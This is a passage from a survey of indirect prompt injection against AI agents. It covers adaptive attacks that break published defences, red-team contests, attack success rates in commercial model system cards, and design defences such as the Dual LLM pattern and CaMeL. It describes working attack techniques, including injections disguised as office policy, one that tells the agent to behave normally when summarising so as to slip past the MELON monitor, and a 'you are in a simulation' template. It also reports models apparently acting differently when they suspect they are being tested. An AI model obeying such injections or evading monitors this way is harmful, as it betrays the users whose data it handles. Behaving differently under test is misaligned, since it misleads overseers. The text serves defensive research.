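Machine learning researchers had already learned this from image classifiers. A tiny change to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers proposed many defences against such changes. Ma and colleagues recount that many of these defences did well against fixed attacks but failed once someone adapted the attack to them. A 2020 study broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, which suggests that people find it difficult to attack their own work hard enough.

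Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when developers kept optimising new attacks against the model as it trained, and even then only to attacks of the same kind. IH-Challenge works in roughly this way, whereas StruQ and SecAlign train models on injections prepared in advance.

Text is harder to attack automatically than images. With image classifiers, a program that follows the model's gradients needs little compute and beats any human attacker. GCG, the equivalent for text, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to optimise 20 tokens, and skilled people still often do better. We therefore learn less when an automated attack fails on a language model than when one fails on an image classifier.

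### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. For most of these, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. In each method of attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate attacks, scores them and uses the best to write the next batch.

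The researchers ran this loop in four ways. Gradient attacks use the model's weights to estimate which tokens to change, but the researchers found them unreliable and tried them on only one defence. In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model makes five attempts at a time, sees the target's responses and a score, and learns from them. It can also read the method section of the paper describing the defence. The search attack keeps a pool of injections, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the promising ones after seeing how the target responded. The fourth method was a contest for human attackers.

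The table shows the results of the search attack on AgentDojo. In each cell, the first number is the success rate of the benchmark's standard static attack. The second is the share of 80 test cases in which the search found a working injection within 800 tries.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
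| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |
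| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% | 0% → 84% |

**Trained models.** Meta-SecAlign 70B is Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injection, so the first row shows the effect of that training. It cut the static attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search attack's only from 100% to 96%. The median number of tries before the search's first success rose from 14 to 37, which is still very few. The reinforcement learning attacker got the StruQ-trained model to print a chosen word in every case tested. Most of its attacks on trained models imitated a system prompt, as one would expect from Ye and colleagues' account of role confusion.

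Among prompt-based defences, Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks on these defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The contrast is a bit misleading, because the 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta-SecAlign, which already resisted static attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely helped even against the static attack. The researchers conclude that such prompts add no robustness, but GPT-5 Mini looks like an exception, since Spotlighting cut the search attack's success on it from 75% to 47%. Some of that difference, about 22 cases, may be luck, because the researchers ran the search once per case and say that results vary a lot between runs. They expect that a larger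 search budget would break GPT-5 Mini in most cases, though they didn't test this.

The search attack succeeded in at least 90% of cases against three of the four detectors on Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard, the fourth, reduced this to 71% but also cut the agent's utility from 74% to 39%. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office procedure, such as a note that company policy requires staff to delete a certain file whenever they reschedule a meeting. A detector strict enough to catch these would also flag a lot of Dana's real mail. The attacker had an unusual advantage because it could see the detector's confidence score after every try.

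Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacking model was told how the defence worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search attack without information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers described MELON to the attacking model, it wrote injections that told the agent to behave normally if its task was to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95%.

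### The contest

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, but didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Together they broke every challenge. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best single participant succeeded in 75%.

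The success rates per submission were much lower. With Spotlighting or prompt sandwiching, between 0.2% and 0.9% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, so the model could resist more than 99% of attempts and still be beaten in every challenge. The contest is weak evidence of how the defences compare. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 44% of the time with Spotlighting and 29% without it, but participants put very different amounts of effort into different challenges.

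### Google's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind has run adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which a user asks the agent to summarise an email or a calendar event. The conversation also contains private information, such as a passport number, and the attacker uses injected text to try to get the agent to send it out.

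The attacker's task is harder in these tests than in the search attack. The attacker can adjust its text on a set of practice conversations, but a single version must then work on 500 others. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of three attack methods still succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to produce.

The researchers then tried eight defences, a mix of prompts and detectors, on Gemini 2.0. Injections optimised against the defended model did at least as well as those optimised against the undefended model in 16 of 24 comparisons. In the other eight comparisons, the defence probably gave the attacker poor feedback without making the model much safer, so a good evaluation should include both kinds of attack.

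Google trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful injections paired with responses that ignored them. The training included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Setting | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (one model writes, another suggests improvements) | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
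| Actor-critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (adds random tokens and keeps those that help) | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points. Google says the training did not noticeably harm the model's general abilities, so this is good evidence for the weak training view. The model learned to ignore strings of random tokens almost completely, even when they came through a tool left out of its training. But it still often obeyed attacks written in ordinary language, and TAP's success rate through the calendar hardly changed. The tests also used the same attack methods that had produced the training data, so a new method might succeed more often.

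The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 without adapting the attack to it, using 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. These injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had relied on this test alone.

A simple warning did more than the training in the calendar setting. A note after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, cut TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. With both the warning and the training, the rate on Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. However, the warning could stop the agent from sharing information when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it works less well against attacks with several steps.

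### Tests in 2026

Later work mostly confirms that static tests overstate how well defences work, but the success rates of adaptive attacks vary widely. Meta-SecAlign is the easiest defence to follow across studies because several groups have attacked it. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacking model on just 100 question-answering examples. Static attacks on the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign succeeded 4% to 7% of the time. A single injection from the trained attacker succeeded 87% of the time on average across 13 benchmarks, and at least one of ten injections almost always succeeded.

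The larger Meta-SecAlign (70B) was also vulnerable to attack methods developed on other models and for a different goal. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed new methods for optimising attack strings, and the best of these succeeded in every test on Meta-SecAlign, compared with 82% for the strongest tuned version of an existing method. The attacks in *Learning to Inject* (2026) succeeded only about 22% of the time on the same model, but the attacker had less access and fewer queries.

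Results for GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model that OpenAI trained to resist injection, show how much such scores depend on the attacker. On AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. PISmith's attacker succeeded 24% of the time with one attempt and 38% with ten. When Yin and colleagues trained the attacker on a wider range of tasks, the rates against the same model rose to 52% and 75%.

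Stronger models did better in a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025, and an attack counted only if the agent carried it out and hid it from the user in its final answer. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Participants kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate against every model, so they apparently weren't running out of ideas.

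The contest also showed that an attack that breaks one model can break others. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, but attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which tells the agent it is in a simulation, needed only small changes to work in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

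Newer training methods are the main evidence against the pattern. PIPETTE, covered in the previous section, kept the strongest adaptive attack's success rate at 10% or less. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports similar results for RETA, which also rewards its simulated attacker for finding varied strategies. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time, averaging 2.9% on one model and 3.8% on another. These results are much better than Meta-SecAlign's, but they come from the defences' developers. In image recognition, developers' own adaptive tests were often too weak.

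### How much real attackers can do

The search attack broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every case, so the failures aren't limited to small or old models, though people who favour training can point out that many of the broken defences, such as StruQ, used them. Size and general ability don't seem to be what protects a model. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance, and they think the developer's training methods matter more. That supports the weak training view, since it suggests some developers have found better training than others.

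A better objection is that the experiments gave the attackers help that a real attacker might not have. Nasr and colleagues allowed large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their search didn't need many tries, though. When it succeeded, the median number before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Its main advantage was access to the user's request and the agent's response to each attempt. The stranger who emails Dana sees only whether a payroll file arrives.

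Ma and colleagues tested something closer to this. Their attacker, AutoDojo, doesn't know the defence or the user's request. It learns only how often an injection succeeds, and revises it for six rounds. Against agents protected by PIGuard, it succeeded 28% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0% for the static attack on both. The search attack had succeeded 49% to 71% of the time against PIGuard on other models. The tests differ in several ways, but limited feedback probably makes attacks considerably harder, though they still succeed too often when a payroll file is at stake.

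A patient attacker could also get better feedback by rehearsing on the same assistant with an invented firm and inbox. The rehearsal would be less useful if Dana's tools or requests were unusual, but Google's attacks show that one text can work across hundreds of conversations the attacker has never seen. An injection that succeeds once won't work every time, but when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half still worked, which is much worse for Dana than the roughly 0.5% chance that a fresh attempt might have.

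Making attacks harder helps less when the attacker can rehearse privately. Shi and colleagues argue that it is worthwhile even if no defence is perfect, because it deters some attackers and makes others easier to detect. Suppose a defence raises the number of tries needed from 14 to 37. If each try is an email to Dana, her firm has more chances to notice. If the attacker can rehearse privately, the firm sees one email, and the extra tries probably cost the attacker a few dollars. Even then, the defence stops people who copy a known attack, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful for this.

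Nasr and colleagues say that a defence can't be considered robust if any adaptive attack beats it. That is the right standard for a guarantee, but an experiment that gives the attacker 800 tries and full feedback probably overstates how often attackers would succeed against a firm.

### What the results mean for the harness

Only three of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested train the model they protect. The other nine are prompts, detectors and similar checks that a harness can add to an unchanged model, and most of them failed just as badly, so these results don't show that harness defences work better than training. Adaptive attacks are a problem for any defence that depends on a model judging text correctly, whether that model is the one being protected or a separate detector.

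The strong harness view relies on limits to what the agent can do, which Nasr and colleagues didn't test. They left out CaMeL and similar systems because the agent in these systems makes its plan before it reads any injection, so the attack was bound to fail in most of their test cases. They add that such systems suit only some tasks and reduce utility. Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL and found it the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest loss of ordinary utility on four of the five models.

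## How current commercial models score

Most of the trained models discussed so far were small, and the researchers who trained them had far less data and computing power than the companies that sell agents. If training is solving indirect prompt injection, the newest commercial models should be the first to show it. Anthropic publishes detailed results for its Claude models in system cards, the reports on abilities and safety that accompany each release. Recent cards give attack success rates with the company's injection detectors switched off, which is about as close as outsiders can get to measuring the model alone. These rates are the strongest evidence that training can fix the problem, although one test from September 2026 is hard to reconcile with the strong form of that view.

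### Claude without injection safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) compares that model with three slightly older ones on four tests. One is a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with AI developers and with government institutes in the UK and US. Competition participants wrote its 1,130 attacks, each of which worked on several models. Each attack is meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data or moving money, in one of 28 scenarios.

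Two more tests use Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which makes 200 attempts at each scenario. In one, the agent writes code, and in the other, it operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. For the last test, professional attackers prepared injections for a web-browsing agent, with ten attempts per scenario.

For the Gray Swan benchmark, the table shows the chance that an attack succeeds within fifteen attempts. The other columns show the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All four models could reason before acting.

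| Model | Gray Swan benchmark | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded about three to thirteen times less often than attacks on Opus 4.8, depending on the test, which is a large improvement for one generation. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and found the improvement more exciting than any of its other scores.

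Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios, but in none when it ran with auto mode, a set of safeguards around the model that a later section covers. Some of the coverage made the result sound better than it was, including The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reported the success rate of zero.

The table also shows that a model's resistance in one setting is a poor predictor of its resistance in another. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but browser attacks succeeded against it in more than half of the scenarios. Sonnet 5 has the worst Gray Swan score of the four models but the best browser score. If these models had learned a general rule not to obey instructions in tool output, we would expect the setting to matter less.

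### How the risk grows with repeated attempts

In the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or 3.0%, for fifteen attempts and about 86% for a thousand. The measured rate for fifteen attempts was 2.0%. Rounding could explain much of that gap, but the gap is clearer for other models. The next table includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same benchmark and two older Claude results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported the Opus 4.5 figures, which come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures, which are for computer use.

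| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

This can happen even if attempts don't affect each other, as long as some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 6% chance of success in one scenario out of 30, and no chance in the rest. The average success rate is then 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after fifteen, the same as Opus 5's scores. But after a thousand attempts it is only 3.3%, because attacks never succeed in the other 29 scenarios.

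When Shade attacked Opus 5 in the computer use test, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had had the same chance of succeeding, we would expect successes in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

Opus 5's two scores are compatible with a 3% chance of a breach after a thousand attempts, and nearly compatible with 86%. The actual figure is probably between the two. For Opus 4.5, the risk almost doubled between the tenth attempt and the hundredth, so assuming that the risk levels off early would be unwise.

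If an agent reads 10,000 web pages a month, and one page in a thousand contains an injection as good as those in the benchmark, the agent will encounter ten injections a month. At a 0.2% success rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2%. The owner of one agent might accept that risk, but a company with a thousand such agents should expect about 20 successful attacks a month. Uneven risk doesn't change this average, but it concentrates the successful attacks on fewer agents.

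An attacker who has chosen Dana's firm isn't limited to an average scenario either, and can try different pretexts and requests until one works like the weak scenario in the example, where a dozen attempts give a better than even chance of success. For a target like Dana, the number of scenarios with at least one success is therefore more informative than the share of attempts that succeed. Opus 5 still has 11 such scenarios in the browser test and 13 in the coding test.

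### A stronger attacker

Anthropic warns in its cards that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. Its own results have quickly become outdated. It stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attack on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had failed in all 200 attempts. In July, attacks on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios, most likely because the attacks had improved.

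Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on Gray Swan's benchmark after its expansion to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.2% to 0.4% at one attempt and from 2.0% to 4.8% at fifteen. Fable 5.1 did better than any earlier Claude model, with rates of 0.1% and 1.0%, but these come from only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the true single-attempt rate for such attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%.

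The other comparison is much less favorable. Gray Swan made a new version of Shade for coding and trained it for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions then attacked the same 40 scenarios with no injection safeguards in place.

| Model | Older Shade | Newer Shade | Requests that another model answered (older Shade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | None |
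| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 57% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 99% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 95% |

The model that had looked almost immune in July lost more than nine attempts out of ten in September.

The last column makes these results harder to interpret. To prevent misuse by users, Anthropic's products can pass a request to an older model when a classifier detects that it may involve hacking or biology. The September tests included this fallback for the first time, and in coding the older model was Opus 4.8, which is easier to attack. This probably explains why Opus 5's rate against the older Shade rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

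All of the newer Shade's successes against Fable 5.1 came through the fallback, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but those requests are not a fair sample because the classifier had already diverted the ones that looked most like hacking. The most dangerous injections may well have been among those diverted.

Sonnet 5 allows a cleaner comparison because it answered all its own requests in the older test. The newer attacker's success rate against it was about 65 times as high. Anthropic also reports that some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and Fable 5 themselves, but does not give their share. The fallback therefore seems very unlikely to explain most of the general rise.

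Anthropic calls the new test a useful stress test in which the attacker is much better placed than a real one. Shade practised on the same 40 scenarios that Gray Swan used for the test, and it had 200 attempts at each. The stranger who writes to Dana doesn't know exactly how her firm has set up its assistant, and 200 strange emails would attract attention. These are good reasons not to treat 91% as a forecast, though an attacker may still be able to practise in private on the same model.

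The July tests were also easier for the new models to resist than a real attack might be, because Gray Swan trained the older Shade against previous Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the new ones. Anthropic describes a similar procedure for the September browser test, which used attacks that professionals had developed against Opus 4.7. Google's tests of Gemini showed that attacks tuned to one model can be much less effective against its successor. So some of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may be due only to outdated attacks.

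Letting skilled people attack the new model directly would be a good way to find out. Earlier system cards included results from a bug bounty in which participants attacked Anthropic's latest model at the time. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card, so the July results include no such test.

### Opus 5.5 and pasted text

Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, came out on September 22. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it performed about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in the card. But the card's summary follows this with a warning that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. If the tests showed no decline, the weakness must be in something they don't measure.

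One candidate is text that users paste into the conversation. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, lists pasted text among the areas where the model behaves differently from Opus 5. The two statements may not be connected, but pasted text is a gap in any defence that relies on role tags. Suppose Dana copies the supplier's email into the chat and asks for a summary. The harness tags the whole message as hers, including the request for the payroll file. A model that had learned to rely more on the tags could become safer with tool output but less safe with pasted text.

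A harness could reduce the problem by letting Dana attach the email as a document with its own tag. It can't do much if she pastes the text, since it can't reliably distinguish her words from the email's.

### Comparisons with other companies' models

On the July version of the Gray Swan benchmark, every Claude model in the comparison did better than every model from another company. These are the chances of a success within fifteen attempts:

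| Model | Success within fifteen attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attack attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than a series of fifteen attempts against Opus 5. In September, the best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2%. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%.

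Anthropic published this comparison, which could bias it towards Claude, though one part of the method works against Claude. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection safeguards but reached the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some. The choice of attacks could matter more. Models targeted in a competition tend to do worse on a benchmark made from its results, because some of the attacks exploit their particular weaknesses. In September, Anthropic therefore left out the models that had been targets in the recent competitions. In July it had included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been a target, and cautioned that its score wasn't directly comparable.

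The ranking also agrees with the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of 13 models. The lead is probably real, but it is on attacks of a known kind, and we don't have results for the newer version of Shade against models from other companies.

### Injections that change what the agent writes

These tests mostly look for harmful actions. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) also tests whether injected text can change the agent's answer. The researchers, who work at the security company HiddenLayer, ran 32 model configurations five times each through 2,323 scenarios in which instructions of different rank conflict. Another 365 scenarios without conflicts served as a check on ordinary performance.

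In some scenarios, the user challenges the developer's rules. For example, the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". In the others, the user asks for something harmless, such as a summary of the latest emails, and a tool's output contains an instruction. The model fails if it follows that instruction, even if it also completes the user's task. This criterion covers Dana's case, which a literal reading of OpenAI's formula for the instruction hierarchy misses.

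The configurations passed between 32.9% and 97.8% of the tests overall. On average they passed 84.6% of the tests where the developer and the user conflicted, but 69.6% of those where the user and a tool conflicted. A high score on the first kind didn't guarantee a high score on the second. Role tags mark the lower-ranking text in both cases, so a model that followed the ranking should do about equally well on both, unless the tool tests are harder for some other reason.

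The 30% failure rate and the 0.2% that Opus 5 scored on Gray Swan's benchmark measure different things. The 30% is an average over strong and weak models, with every category of test weighted equally. Some of the failures are harmless, as when a tool output gets the model to add emoji or write in capital letters, and a developer might reasonably put little effort into training a model to resist those.

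The results by category are more useful than the average. In the tests with tool output, the models were better at refusing to disclose information or take unauthorised actions than at preventing injections from altering the answer or diverting them from the user's task. Several models that resisted unauthorised actions fairly reliably still changed the language or facts of an answer when a tool output contained an instruction to do so. The benchmark includes injected instructions to lie, invent something or leave something out.

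This pattern is awkward for anyone who wants the harness to make up for the model's weaknesses. Limits on tools and recipients can't protect the content of a summary, which seems to be where the models are weakest. Developers have presumably concentrated on preventing theft and destruction, which are worse. Even someone who accepts the strong harness view for harmful actions has a good reason to want better training against other attacks, such as those that alter summaries.

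When the developer's rules conflicted with the user's request, the models were worst at following limits on which tools they could call. Forbidding the sending tool in the system prompt is evidently a poor substitute for removing it. McCauley and colleagues also added warnings about untrusted tool output to the system prompt. These helped some models, but the benefit also depended on how the injection reached the model. Since the scenarios come from fixed templates, the results probably overstate how well the models would do against an attacker who adapts.

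### Where the improvement comes from

Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at almost everything, including coding, mathematics and computer use. Its better resistance to injections could come from training against them or from a better understanding of what users want. If resistance comes with general ability, it should keep improving as models do. If it comes from specific training, it depends on how much effort each company makes and which attacks it trains against.

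Several comparisons suggest that general ability isn't enough to make a model resist prompt injection. Anthropic describes its Opus and Mythos models as more capable than Sonnet 5, but browser attacks succeeded about 30 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly more resistant than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, completed only 3.3% of the challenges in a test of cyber operations, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5. Yet in coding and computer use, Haiku 5.5 resisted adaptive attackers about as well as Anthropic's best models did.

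Other results suggest that greater capability helps a model resist injection. Haiku 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly in scenarios where the model operates a computer through its screen. Among the three GPT-5.6 models, the most capable was also the most resistant. Reasoning before acting cut the newer Shade's success rate against Sonnet 5 from 40% to 19%, but gave Opus 5 no such benefit.

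Training the same base model with and without examples of injections, then attacking both versions, would show how much the examples help. SecAlign and similar projects did this with small models. Without such results for commercial models, outsiders can see that the newest Claude models resist known attacks much better, but not how much of the improvement comes from training on injections. They also can't check how closely a company's training data resembles the attacks in a benchmark. Anthropic says that its browser test environments never appear in training, which reduces this concern, but the training data could still include similar attacks in other environments.

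Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, measurements inside the model suggested that it thought it was being tested and that this influenced a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. The audit covered general behaviour, not injections specifically, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little evidence of how this suspicion changes a model's behaviour.

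Signs of a test could raise or lower a model's injection scores. A model that detects them may check for planted instructions more carefully than it would in Dana's inbox, which would make the published scores too good. But a model that treats its surroundings as simulated may also treat sending a file as harmless, which may be why the simulation template did so well in the public competition.

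## Systems that keep untrusted text out of the agent's plan

Current models' scores estimate how often an attack on them succeeds. Other designs are built on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, and are meant to limit what the attacker gains. Dana's assistant decides what to do in the same context window where it reads what strangers have written, and these designs separate the two jobs.

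### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed an assistant with two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees text from outside. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, carries material between them and gives the privileged model only a name for each piece. Dana's request for a summary would go like this:

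1. The privileged model asks for today's mail. The controller fetches the six messages, stores them as $VAR1 and reports only that $VAR1 exists.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller sends the messages to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to Dana.

The request for the payroll file reaches only the quarantined model, which can't open files or send mail. Even if that model obeys the stranger, it can only write a bad summary. But the summary could include an image whose web address contains text from another of Dana's messages, and displaying the image would send that text to the stranger's server. Willison would therefore restrict links and images to approved sites.

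The design works only if free text from the quarantined model never reaches the privileged one, since that text could carry the injection. Willison allows one exception, for answers, such as a category, that the controller can check against a fixed list. He called his solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build and less pleasant to use than an ordinary assistant, and one programming mistake that lets outside text through would undo the protection. It also doesn't protect Dana if she pastes the stranger's email into her request, because it treats everything she types as trusted.

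### CaMeL

Two years later, the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) described a gap in this design and proposed a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison accepted the criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

If Dana asks her assistant to send the payroll file to her firm's new accountant, whose address is in this morning's email, the privileged model plans this correctly. But the quarantined model has to find the address, and the stranger's email may cause it to return the stranger's address instead. The file would then go to the wrong person even though the plan hasn't changed.

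In CaMeL, the privileged model first turns the user's request, and nothing else, into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Dana it might write:

```
mail = read_mail("today")
address = ask_reader("Find the new accountant's address", mail)
payroll = open_file("payroll")
send_mail(to=address, attachment=payroll)
```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model. An interpreter, itself ordinary software, runs the program and attaches tags called capabilities to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, describes two of these tags, one for where the value came from and one for who may read it. A value computed from another inherits its tags.

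| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `mail` | Senders outside the firm | Dana |
| `address` | Senders outside the firm, through `mail` | Dana |
| `payroll` | The firm's own files | Dana and the accounts staff |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. A policy for sending mail might require a recipient the firm already trusts. The stranger's address fails, so the interpreter refuses to send the file or asks Dana to approve it. The email's wording doesn't affect the result because the check doesn't use it.

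But the real accountant's address came from the same mail and would fail too. The interpreter can detect a risky flow of data but not whether it is an attack, so Dana gets the same question either way. To answer it well, she needs to know the accountant's address from another source.

Her original request is easier to handle. The program that produces the summary doesn't open the payroll file, and nothing in the mail can add a line that does.

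*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo and completed a similar share of tasks to an undefended agent. However, in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the loss of completed tasks at up to 30% for CaMeL and a similar system, and Ma and colleagues also found a large loss. The planner has to write correct code for data it hasn't seen, so the loss probably depends a lot on which model does the planning.

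Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who are asked too many questions approve actions carelessly. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble with this kind of policy.

The tags also have to track how data affects the program's decisions. Suppose a program sends a supplier one of two letters, depending on whether the supplier's email mentions a cancelled order. The firm wrote both letters, so neither is tagged as untrusted, but the sender of the email has chosen which one goes out. Dongol shows that tags that track only data are not enough for some plans. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to prevent this, but Dongol's proofs don't cover it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises a related problem with Python, whose handling of errors and types makes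 it hard to work out in advance where information can go.

### FIDES and information-flow control

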